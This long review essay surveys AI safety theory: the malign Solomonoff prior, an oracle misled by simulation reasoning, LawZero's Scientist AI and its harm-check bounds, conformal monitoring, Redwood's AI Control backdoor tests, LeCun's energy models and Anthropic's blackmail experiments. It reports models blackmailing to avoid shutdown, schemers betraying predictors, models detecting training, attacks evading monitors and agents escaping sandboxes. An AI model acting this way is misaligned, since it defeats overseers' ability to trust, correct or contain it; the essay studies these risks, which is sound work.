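One program predicts the camera's signal by simulating our universe and reading off the signal. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings discover that their own world is a short program, realise that predictors elsewhere may be giving it weight, and arrange for its output to match the camera's signal. Their program gains weight with each correct forecast, until a decision they care about comes up and they change the forecast.

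Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses an invented programming language to explain why a short program might take such a roundabout route. The programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type one long command that means "run the following as ordinary Python" and put the real program in quotation marks. If the language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them. A simple universe with intelligent inhabitants could offer a similar shortcut to good predictions.

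To estimate how many bytes it takes to describe such a universe, Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output might take 16 bytes together, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so describing the extra universe would add little to the total.

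The hostile program could be shorter than the honest one. Suppose our universe has $10^{24}$ planets, so the honest program needs about 80 bits to pick out ours. The beings in the other universe care only about planets where someone relies on such a predictor. If there are a million of those, the hostile program needs only about 20 bits to pick out ours, 60 fewer. If describing their universe takes 40 bits more than describing ours, the hostile program is still 20 bits shorter and gets about a million times the weight. If it takes 100 bits more, the hostile program gets about a trillionth of the honest one's weight. As with the thousand schemers, the result depends on program lengths that nobody can measure.

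Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and later turn hostile without being longer than one that just predicts correctly. The hypothesis in the argument by Cohen and colleagues was longer because it had to include the date of the change. In Xu's argument, the program contains only the laws of a universe, whose inhabitants work out for themselves when to betray the predictor, so the betrayal adds nothing to the program's length. The bound on Solomonoff's total loss doesn't rule out such a betrayal either.

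### Objections to the malign prior

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) doubted that the beings could do what the argument requires. They live inside one of the programs that the predictor runs, so they would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using far less computing power than the predictor does. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because the same problem usually has both very efficient and very inefficient solutions. That seems right in general, but this particular problem may not have an efficient solution.

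Rival groups of beings might also cancel out each other's influence, but Xu thinks a single simple universe could dominate any given decision because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length. Another possible defence is to choose the predictor's programming language at random, using details of history that would take a lot of computation to simulate, so that nobody could prepare for it.

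A speed prior would help too, since evolving a civilisation takes a long time. But Xu reports Hubinger's counterargument that a fast program can search for another program to do the task, and restricting the search to fast programs would make it take longer. The program it finds may therefore have time to scheme.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes starting as a sceptic and coming to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff induction, like AIXI, doesn't assume that it is running on a computer somewhere in the world. It therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a machine's sensors rather than from inside a star, and a universe full of beings who care about such machines would explain why the data come from there. But the argument requires that universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly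 early, have vast computing power and contain beings who want to influence other universes. Every important decision that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

One commenter proposed a computable version that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and keeps a similar bound on total error. Another replied that the time limit would exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program might be a predictor with goals of its own. The bound on total error, this commenter argued, wouldn't stop such a program from waiting for the right moment to act on them.

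This argument relies on Bayesian premises even more than the counting argument does. It requires a predictor that averages over programs, gives more weight to short ones and always predicts according to the posterior. A network trained by SGD has one set of weights and limited computation per token. If SGD doesn't sample from a simplicity prior, we have no reason to think a simulated civilisation would influence the result.

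Some researchers think the problem extends further. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* says it would also arise in convolutional networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. A review of Xu's post argues that any powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, tries to explain its own observations rather than the world, and can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators. Such a system could reach the dangerous conclusion by reasoning alone, without simulating another universe.

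### An honest oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, develops that possibility without the Solomonoff prior. People in a dispute with an alien civilisation ask an honest oracle whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of having gone to war or of having surrendered. War would turn out better by any ordinary calculation. But the oracle reasons that a moment like this happens once in reality, while other civilisations may have simulated it millions of times to influence oracles, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', and that they will show it an approving president only if it advises surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender, and the people lose their territory.

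The Solomonoff version becomes a special case if one weights possible observers by the length of the program that picks them out instead of counting simulations. Matolcsi thinks this kind of weighting may be needed in an infinite universe but has mostly confused the discussion.

He mostly blames asking for a probability. Suppose there is one real dispute, which decides the fate of a trillion planets, and a million simulated ones, each of which affects resources worth one planet. The chance of being in the real dispute is about one in a million, but the real decision matters a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined. A decision-maker who weights each possibility by what is at stake will act as though the dispute is real, while an oracle that reports plain probabilities will describe the simulations.

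This argument assumes that the oracle uses Bayesian reasoning about its own situation, and evidence about SGD doesn't affect that assumption. Any system that assigned probabilities to being simulated and let them determine its forecasts would be vulnerable, however its developers had trained it. Matolcsi doubts that this will matter in the near future. The oracle in the story is honest, so its developers could also have asked it how likely it thought a simulation was, and what it would have predicted if it weren't in one.

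## Building safety on a Bayesian posterior

The oracle in Matolcsi's story misleads people because it gives them one averaged probability, in which a strange hypothesis outweighs a sensible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a safety check that runs before an AI agent acts. The check calculates the probability of harm under each hypothesis that is still plausible, and uses the highest probability instead of an average.

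### The most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

They compare the situation to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote may go against that expert. But if people use the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, the true chance can't be higher, because the expert who is right is on the committee. The drawback is that one badly mistaken member can block everything, so the posterior has to be used to choose the members.

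Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability, and call one plausible if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose the true hypothesis $h^*$ is on the list and $\alpha < \delta P(h^*)$, where $P(h^*)$ is its prior. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid h^*) \le \max_{h\ \text{plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid h)$$

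The data needn't be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees. The proof uses the fact that when data come from $h^*$, the reciprocal of the posterior of $h^*$ never rises on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. If it never does, the posterior of $h^*$ stays above $\delta P(h^*)$, and so above $\alpha$, which keeps $h^*$ among the plausible hypotheses.

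Suppose four hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 1% |
| C | 0.09 | 20% |
| D | 0.01 | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, A, B and C are plausible and the check uses 20%, while the posterior average is 3%. If an engineer blocks anything above 10%, the pessimistic rule would block this action and the average would allow it.

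The condition on $\alpha$ is strict, though. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a 90% guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have had a prior above one half. If its prior was one in a million and the engineer wants a 99% guarantee, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-8}$, which is low enough for D to veto the action too. With Solomonoff's prior and a true program of 1,000 bits, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-303}$. If the true hypothesis isn't on the list, the guarantee doesn't apply.

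Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns. A hidden ten-bit code determines each lever's average reward, and the machine explodes if a reward is too large, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. All 1,024 codes are equally likely at first, so a 90% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. A large $\alpha$ blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the pessimistic check did about as well as one that used the posterior average. The guarantee holds, but in this test it kept the agent safe mostly by preventing it from acting.

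Learning what counts as harm poses another problem. One hypothesis may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. Their forecasts are identical as long as the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the wrong hypothesis, the one about records. With a small enough $\alpha$, both hypotheses very probably remain plausible until the first failure, so a check that counts tampering as harm could block the first attempt. This protection no longer holds after an attempt succeeds.

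### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal argument for its safety. The core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, whereas a language model returns probabilities for which words come next. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor is given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05.

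The design is meant to remove two suspected causes of unwanted goals. The first is training on human text, which may teach a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The second is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the effect its answers have on a grader, as the experiments on o3 showed.

To prevent imitation, developers would first rewrite the training data in a process called contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be entered as facts. Every other statement would be recorded as a claim, with its source, place and date. For example, the data would say that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the claim is true becomes an unobserved variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability.

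Suppose a source is twice as likely to publish a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. Ten independent sources would then raise even odds to 1,024 to 1. A hundred websites that copied one article would raise them only to 2 to 1, because the original article explains all the copies. A language model that imitates text would be more likely to repeat the claim if there were more copies.

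Whenever a record reports a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the record. This is meant to give the predictor practice at judging truth even in subjects with few direct measurements. But "X is true" might come to mean "most experts say X", which explains nearly the same records. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would also have to fit the measurements, paraphrases and contradictions in the data, and that the extra complexity would count against it. That is a fair answer for chemistry, but a weaker one for subjects where expert opinion is nearly all the evidence.

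The paper doesn't provide an algorithm for contextualization, and the boundary between facts and claims isn't settled. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the paper would record a published scientific theory as a claim by the theory's authors.

### Predicting and releasing an answer

Developers then train the predictor towards the posterior, given a fixed dataset and a prior that favours short descriptions. The predictor can answer in one step, or a second component, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements. If the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might generate steps of a proof. The predictor assigns a probability to each step, and the system averages over several such proof sketches. Training penalises inconsistencies between probabilities, such as the violations of the law of total probability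 that Potash measured in current models. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to have a unique minimum at the posterior, but they only outline the objective's structure.

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release the predictor's answer. It has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it isn't. If the difference is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the estimate.

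The scaffold measures the difference in log-odds. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, a rise to 30% would be 3.7 units. A rise from one in a million to two in a million is 0.69 units, about the same as from 10% to 18%. This makes the check sensitive to very rare disasters, if the predictor can estimate such small probabilities.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, since its accuracy and safety both depend on getting close to the posterior. But the whole system still has a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a stricter check withholds more answers.

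### No reward for consequences

A footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup can make the forecast come true by playing badly. LawZero uses this example to explain why an accurate predictor might still be dangerous. If training rewarded a predictor for forecasts that came true after their release, the predictor could learn to make them come true.

Consequence-invariance is the rule that the downstream effects of predictions never serve as a training signal. These effects can't influence the objective, the updates to the weights, or the choice of which version to keep. Training compares the predictor's forecasts only with what the fixed data support, regardless of what anyone would like to happen. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and what happens after release may become ordinary data for a later training run.

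Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, using relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. For any such relabelling, a consequence-invariant predictor must give the same probability to a statement and its relabelled version, and training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

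They illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a move to the right is self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop the predictor from steering. To bring the counter to +5 from anywhere, the predictor would have to make "right" the likelier move at both −3 and +3. But under the mirror symmetry, if "right" is likelier at −3, "left" must be likelier at +3, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer to +5. It could steer to zero, because the symmetry leaves zero unchanged.

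The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse. A future in which people lose control of AI is not the mirror image of one in which they keep it, so the symmetry may not rule out much of what people worry about. The informal rule seems more useful because it removes an obvious incentive to manipulate people. But ordinary pretraining on a fixed collection of text already mostly follows that rule. If base language models imitate dangerous characters, only contextualization can prevent Scientist AI from doing the same.

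The rule is also hard for an organisation to follow. Most developers improve their products by dropping versions whose answers turn out badly for users. Read strictly, the rule forbids LawZero from dropping a version for that reason.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training always stops short of the exact posterior, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. Two numbers then matter:

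- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average of the dangerous shares in the bands, weighted by how often training ends in each band. Every share is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so

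$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If one random predictor in a billion is dangerous at every level of loss, and training makes dangerous predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most $10^{-9} \times 100 = 10^{-7}$. If training could make them a billion times as common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1.

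The theorem is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the paper's example is a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each one 100 dangerous messages. The harm check has to miss all 10,000. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. According to the paper, the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

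Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network, because one flaw can affect thousands of answers. For example, a predictor could be good at chemistry but estimate the same chance of harm whether or not the scaffold releases an answer. The difference between the two estimates would always be zero, so the scaffold would never withhold anything. Training is supposed to include questions about harm, which would penalise this flaw. But the bound covers every level of loss, and nobody knows how common such predictors are at the level of loss where they occur.

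An appendix gives a geometric argument that does not rely on independence. If a predictor's errors pointed in a random direction in 10,000 dimensions, and danger required at least a tenth of the squared error to lie in ten particular dimensions, fewer than one predictor in $10^{796}$ would be dangerous. According to the appendix, this rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes. Neural networks have many such directions, which is why singular learning theory exists.

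Bengio and colleagues argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training has no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Any increase would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to. The experiments by Mingard's team give a rough idea of how large such effects can be. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, training made the combined probability of some functions about a hundred times what it was under the posterior. None of those functions was dangerous, and the experiment couldn't measure how training affects very rare functions, which is what matters for $C_{\text{bad}}$.

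### What the argument leaves unproved

The paper is open about most of its gaps, and some of them are large:

- The posterior itself may not recognise a hazard. If nothing in the data suggests that a compound is poisonous, a predictor that gives out the recipe counts as safe, because the definition of danger uses the posterior. The 2024 bound concerned the true chance of harm.
- Nobody has shown how to carry out contextualization, or that the predictor will understand factual statements as intended.
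- Answers that are safe one at a time may not be safe together. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster and the effects add up, a chance of one in a million becomes 2.2%.
- One of the hypotheses has to be a correct causal model of the world. The paper supports this by noting that natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model.
- The proof that confident errors become rare assumes that the predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it meets in use, which is most of what one would want to prove.
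- Somebody has to specify the harm. A definition that could withstand optimisation would, the paper says, "arguably already solve the alignment problem".

The argument also does not cover misuse by people, isolated honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

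For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior behind the harm check is safe, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result needs no assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it gives no assurance about the system at any particular stage of training.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

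An inner optimiser is part of a trained network that searches for outputs that serve its own goal. Like a schemer, such a network might predict accurately until lying served that goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor at the exact minimum of the loss is the posterior, and that any other predictor could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors. They say this pattern increases the loss and is rare within each band.

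A predictor that understates the risk of harm may barely increase its training loss. Suppose the posterior gives a 30% chance of harm and the predictor says 1%. Under log loss, this raises the expected loss on that question by 0.78 nats. If only one training question in a hundred million is like this, the average loss rises by less than a hundred-millionth of a nat. Training would then do little to correct the error, but this argument depends on such questions being rare.

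Another objection concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned rather than what a person would believe. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center described the problem in 2021. For example, a model might have learned that someone tampered with the harm records and still report that no harm occurred, because people reading the records would conclude that.

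Scientist AI represents the truth of each claim as a variable that anyone can query. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes the aim as estimating what is probably true instead of predicting what a human would say next. The Explainer must also state its reasons in words, and training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

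This is an improvement on asking a chatbot. However, "won't lie" holds only as computation grows without limit, and even then the paper guarantees only that confident errors become rare. The paper also concedes that a network may hold beliefs it never expresses in words. An inner optimiser could use those beliefs while giving coherent explanations, and the defence would again be that dangerous predictors are rare.

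### Approximate posteriors and self-fulfilling forecasts

Computing the posterior exactly is impossible for any model this large. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only as data and computation increase, and that the scaffold should leave wide margins and withhold answers when the predictor is very uncertain. They add that approximation errors don't create an incentive for the predictor to steer the world. That seems right, but withholding answers depends on detecting when the predictor is uncertain, and Young's result shows that a standard measure can fail to do so.

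Some forecasts also change what they forecast. Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if the system announces a risk above 50%, because customers then withdraw their money, and a 5% chance otherwise. Either 90% or 5% would be correct if announced. Scientist AI treats the announcement as an outside intervention and calculates what would follow from each possible figure. The scaffold then chooses among the figures that would be correct if announced, using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful figure.

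In other cases no figure is consistent. Suppose a bank's risk of failing is 80%, but a warning above 50% makes a regulator step in and cuts the risk to 10%. Any figure above 50% is then too high, and any other figure is too low. The scaffold picks the figure with the smallest error, here 50%. These solutions are sensible, but the scaffold's choice affects whether a bank fails. The predictor has no goals because the designers put them in the code around it, where people can at least read them.

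### Can a predictor keep up?

Critics outside LawZero doubt that a system that only predicts could do good science. Observation alone can't settle many causal questions, because two things may be correlated when neither causes the other. Scientists run experiments to settle them, and reinforcement learning lets an AI do something similar by acting and seeing what happens. On this view, a laboratory that forbids its AI to act will fall behind its competitors.

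The objection is partly right. A passive system can learn from experiments that other people have run and from assumptions such as causes coming before their effects, but some questions need new experiments. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can use tools and gather information. Any learned part that chooses what to do should be judged by how much it improves predictions, not by its effect on the world. This could bring back the footballer's incentive, since making the world more predictable also improves predictions. Bengio and colleagues restrict tools to reducing error on the current question and leave the full design of such an agent to later work.

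Another criticism is that someone may ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that involves building a dangerous agent. The harm check is meant to block such a plan, but it can do so only if the designers' definition of harm covers it.

Critics also expect Scientist AI to arrive too late, because the leading companies' models improve quickly and cost a great deal to match. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail for other companies' models. This partly addresses the concern, because a guardrail doesn't have to do everything those models can do. But it must judge their actions correctly, and a stronger agent might learn to find loopholes in a weaker predictor's estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024.

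### Two counts with opposite answers

According to the counting argument for scheming, nearly all the models that do well in training are schemers, whereas according to LawZero's argument, hardly any of the predictors at a given loss are dangerous. In both arguments, performance in training doesn't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, so the answer depends on what people count.

If we count goals, we find many that would lead to scheming, and each takes few bits to specify. If a network can plan, one such goal leads to thousands of coordinated lies. The estimate of $10^{-20{,}000}$ counts answers instead and treats each lie as a separate coincidence, so a network that looks common when we count goals can look extremely rare.

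Belrose and Pope's parody about addition is also an objection to the argument from counting answers. Functions that add correctly are extremely rare among those that fit the training sums, yet training produces one even though no other sums are checked. So training can be likely to produce a pattern of answers even when that pattern is rare and unrewarded.

Strictly speaking, $R_{\text{shell}}$ avoids the parody, because its definition uses random networks, which favour simple functions. But then we can't infer its size from $10^{-20{,}000}$. If one simple flaw makes a millionth of the networks in a band dangerous, a millionfold increase during training would be enough to make the bound uninformative.

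LawZero's version is still the better argument. It assumes only that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors too strongly, not that SGD samples from a posterior, and it states that assumption as a number. Bengio and colleagues propose trying to refute it by searching for dangerous predictors among random and trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that random weights almost never match even a small language model, so the test will be hard to run on networks accurate enough to be useful.

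### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports the money will pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. Be Giant says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

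The published work is still mostly theory. In late November, the list of papers on LawZero's *Research* page included one experiment, which used existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. The list may be missing other work, since it left out the paper with the safety theorem. LawZero doesn't appear to have published any results from a trained Scientist AI predictor, or any measurement of $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$.

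Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, either by switching off some of the activity, as the training technique dropout does, or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise. The researchers suggest that traces like these might let a model recognise when it is in training. This bears on the proposal because a predictor would need that ability to be accurate in training and lie later.

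## Safety analysis without the Bayesian picture

LawZero's safety bound depends on two unmeasured numbers, and several other arguments depend on a prior that nobody can write down. An analyst who sets these arguments aside still has to judge what training will produce and how the resulting model will behave. Some deep learning theorists want to study training the way physicists study complicated systems, predicting their behaviour without treating them as reasoners.

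### A mechanics of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls this programme "learning mechanics". In the analogy, gradients push a network's weights through the space of possible settings much as forces push objects through ordinary space. Researchers know the exact rule of motion because they wrote it, and they can record every weight at every step. The motion is still hard to understand because huge numbers of weights interact with data that nobody can describe simply.

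They point to five kinds of progress. Theorists have solved some small models exactly and found that others become simpler in a limit such as infinite width. Simple laws relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. Engineers have rules for carrying over settings such as the step size from small models to large ones. Networks with different designs often end up with similar internal representations.

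The network that predicts $y$ as $uwx$ is a good example of a solved model. Suppose the correct multiplier is $s$, the inputs have a variance of 1, and both weights start at the same small value. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the product $p = uw$ follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p\,(s-p)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Learning is slow while $p$ is small, then speeds up, and stops when $p$ reaches $s$. Starting from $p = 0.001$, the network gets halfway to $s = 1$ at $t = 3.45$, but halfway to $s = 3$ at $t = 1.33$. Now give a network a separate pair of weights for each of these two patterns. When it has half learned the stronger one, it has learned only about 1% of the weaker one.

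So this equation predicts learning in distinct stages without using a posterior. Unlike singular learning theory, it also gives the timing in training steps, which an engineer monitoring a run wants to know. The two approaches overlap in places. For example, Mingard's team used infinitely wide networks to approximate a posterior, and learning mechanics studies the same infinite-width limit.

Simon and colleagues want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, and they argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. A mature version might predict when an ability will appear, so that developers know when to test for it. But the programme mostly describes averages, and its proponents prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to bounds on the worst case. Even a law that predicted the loss to within a thousandth of a nat could not reveal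 that a model assigns a probability of one in a billion to a catastrophe whose true probability is one in a million, because that error changes the loss by less than a hundredth of that margin.

They also expect the theory to break down in "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". That limitation is reasonable for a simple theory, but a model that behaves well until it sees a particular signal may be one of those special cases.

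### Guarantees that need no prior

Frequentist statistics judges a method by how often it goes wrong, whatever the truth is. Jacob Steinhardt defended this approach in a 2014 essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. One of his main examples is online learning, where a learner makes a forecast each day using the advice of $N$ forecasters, and an adversary may choose the outcomes.

A standard method gives each forecaster a weight, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ after every outcome, and predicts with the weighted average. If the loss is convex and always between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses $\eta$ well, its total loss after $T$ days exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most

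$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N}$$

With 1,000 forecasters and 10,000 days, the excess is at most 186, or less than 0.02 per day. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on any of the forecasters being right.

The weights change as they do under Bayes' rule with a learning rate, but the guarantee has a different basis. Steinhardt reads Solomonoff induction this way too. The mixture predicts nearly as well as any short program does, even if no program produced the data. An analyst can use the algorithm and its bound without assuming that the prior describes anyone's beliefs.

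This kind of bound only compares the learner with the forecasters on its list, so it does not help if they all miss the same danger. A total excess of 186 also allows 186 complete failures on days when the best forecaster was right, and these could come at any time.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee about individual errors. Suppose a red team (people hired to attack a system) makes 99 attempts at sabotage, and a monitor gives each one a suspicion score. The developer sets the alarm to go off for any score at or above the fifth-lowest. If the next attempt is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the monitor has at most a 5% chance of missing it. This holds even for a poor monitor, but a poor monitor will meet the guarantee by raising the alarm on nearly everything.

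The condition "of the same kind", which statisticians call exchangeability, fails if an AI system can study the monitor and choose an attack that the red team never tried. The 5% is also an average, so one type of attack might account for all the misses and get through every time. For a miss rate of one in a million, the developer would need to set the alarm using at least 999,999 attempts.

*AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, deals more directly with the possibility of a hostile model. The researchers assumed that GPT-4 might be trying to slip backdoors into the code it wrote, and had a red team make it do so as cleverly as they could. The defenders had a weaker model they trusted and a small amount of human labour for checking code. This method doesn't require knowing how likely a model is to scheme, so it avoids the dispute about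 counting arguments. But the test depends on the red team's skill, and a more capable model may think of an attack the team didn't.

### Energies in place of probabilities

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to remove probabilities from the machine itself. LeCun (2022) calls probabilistic models intractable in continuous domains. A language model can give every possible next token a probability and make the probabilities add up to one because the number of tokens is limited. The next second of a video is a list of millions of numbers, and a model would have to do the same for every possible list.

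An energy-based model gives a number $E(x,y)$ to each pair of a situation $x$ and an outcome $y$, with low energies for pairs that go together. One can turn energies into probabilities by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{\int e^{-E(x,y')}\,dy'}$$

but the integral is the part that nobody can compute, and LeCun proposes to do without it. His preferred design, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), also avoids predicting every detail. *Objective-Driven AI*, a listener's notes on one of his talks, gives the example of predicting that water will ripple, without predicting the shape of each ripple. A danger in training such a model is that it may give everything the same representation, which makes prediction easy and useless.

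Giving up the integral makes safety harder to analyze. Suppose a robot's model assigns an energy of 0 to a smooth journey, 2 to a delay and 4 to a collision. If these are the only outcomes, the formula gives a collision a probability of 1.6%. If there are 1,000 different ways to be delayed, each with an energy of 2, the probability of a collision falls to 0.013%, although its energy hasn't changed. Energies are enough to choose the most plausible outcome, but applying a rule such as "stop if the risk of a collision exceeds 1%" requires the probability.

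LeCun's own safety case relies on planning. The machine would use its world model, which predicts the results of actions, to find the plan that minimizes a cost function, in which the designers would include guardrails. LeCun (2024) says such systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts them with language models, which depend on fine-tuning for safety.

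LeCun has a point, because a planner checks every action against its guardrails before acting, while fine-tuning only makes bad behaviour less likely. But the guardrails are hard to write. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* criticises LeCun for not specifying them or the component meant to adjust them. A guardrail against injuring people has to detect injuries in the world model's abstract representation. If the model sometimes fails to represent an injury, a planner that searches through enough plans will probably find one of those cases, much as the hospital planner found a plan that fooled its classifier. Bengio's harm check also needs a definition of harm, but the predictor behind it isn't supposed to search for ways to achieve a goal.

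LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that aims to build world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion, and that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA's training but found current models brittle. So there is no powerful system of this kind on which to test the safety claims.

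The proposal also does not help with the language models that already act as agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) covers LeCun's response to recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In Seoul in October, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*). A leak explains how an agent got out, but an investigator would also want to know why it tried to.

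### Training a model and seeing what happens

Developers can answer some questions about training by changing the training and measuring the result. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when given the chance.

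| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

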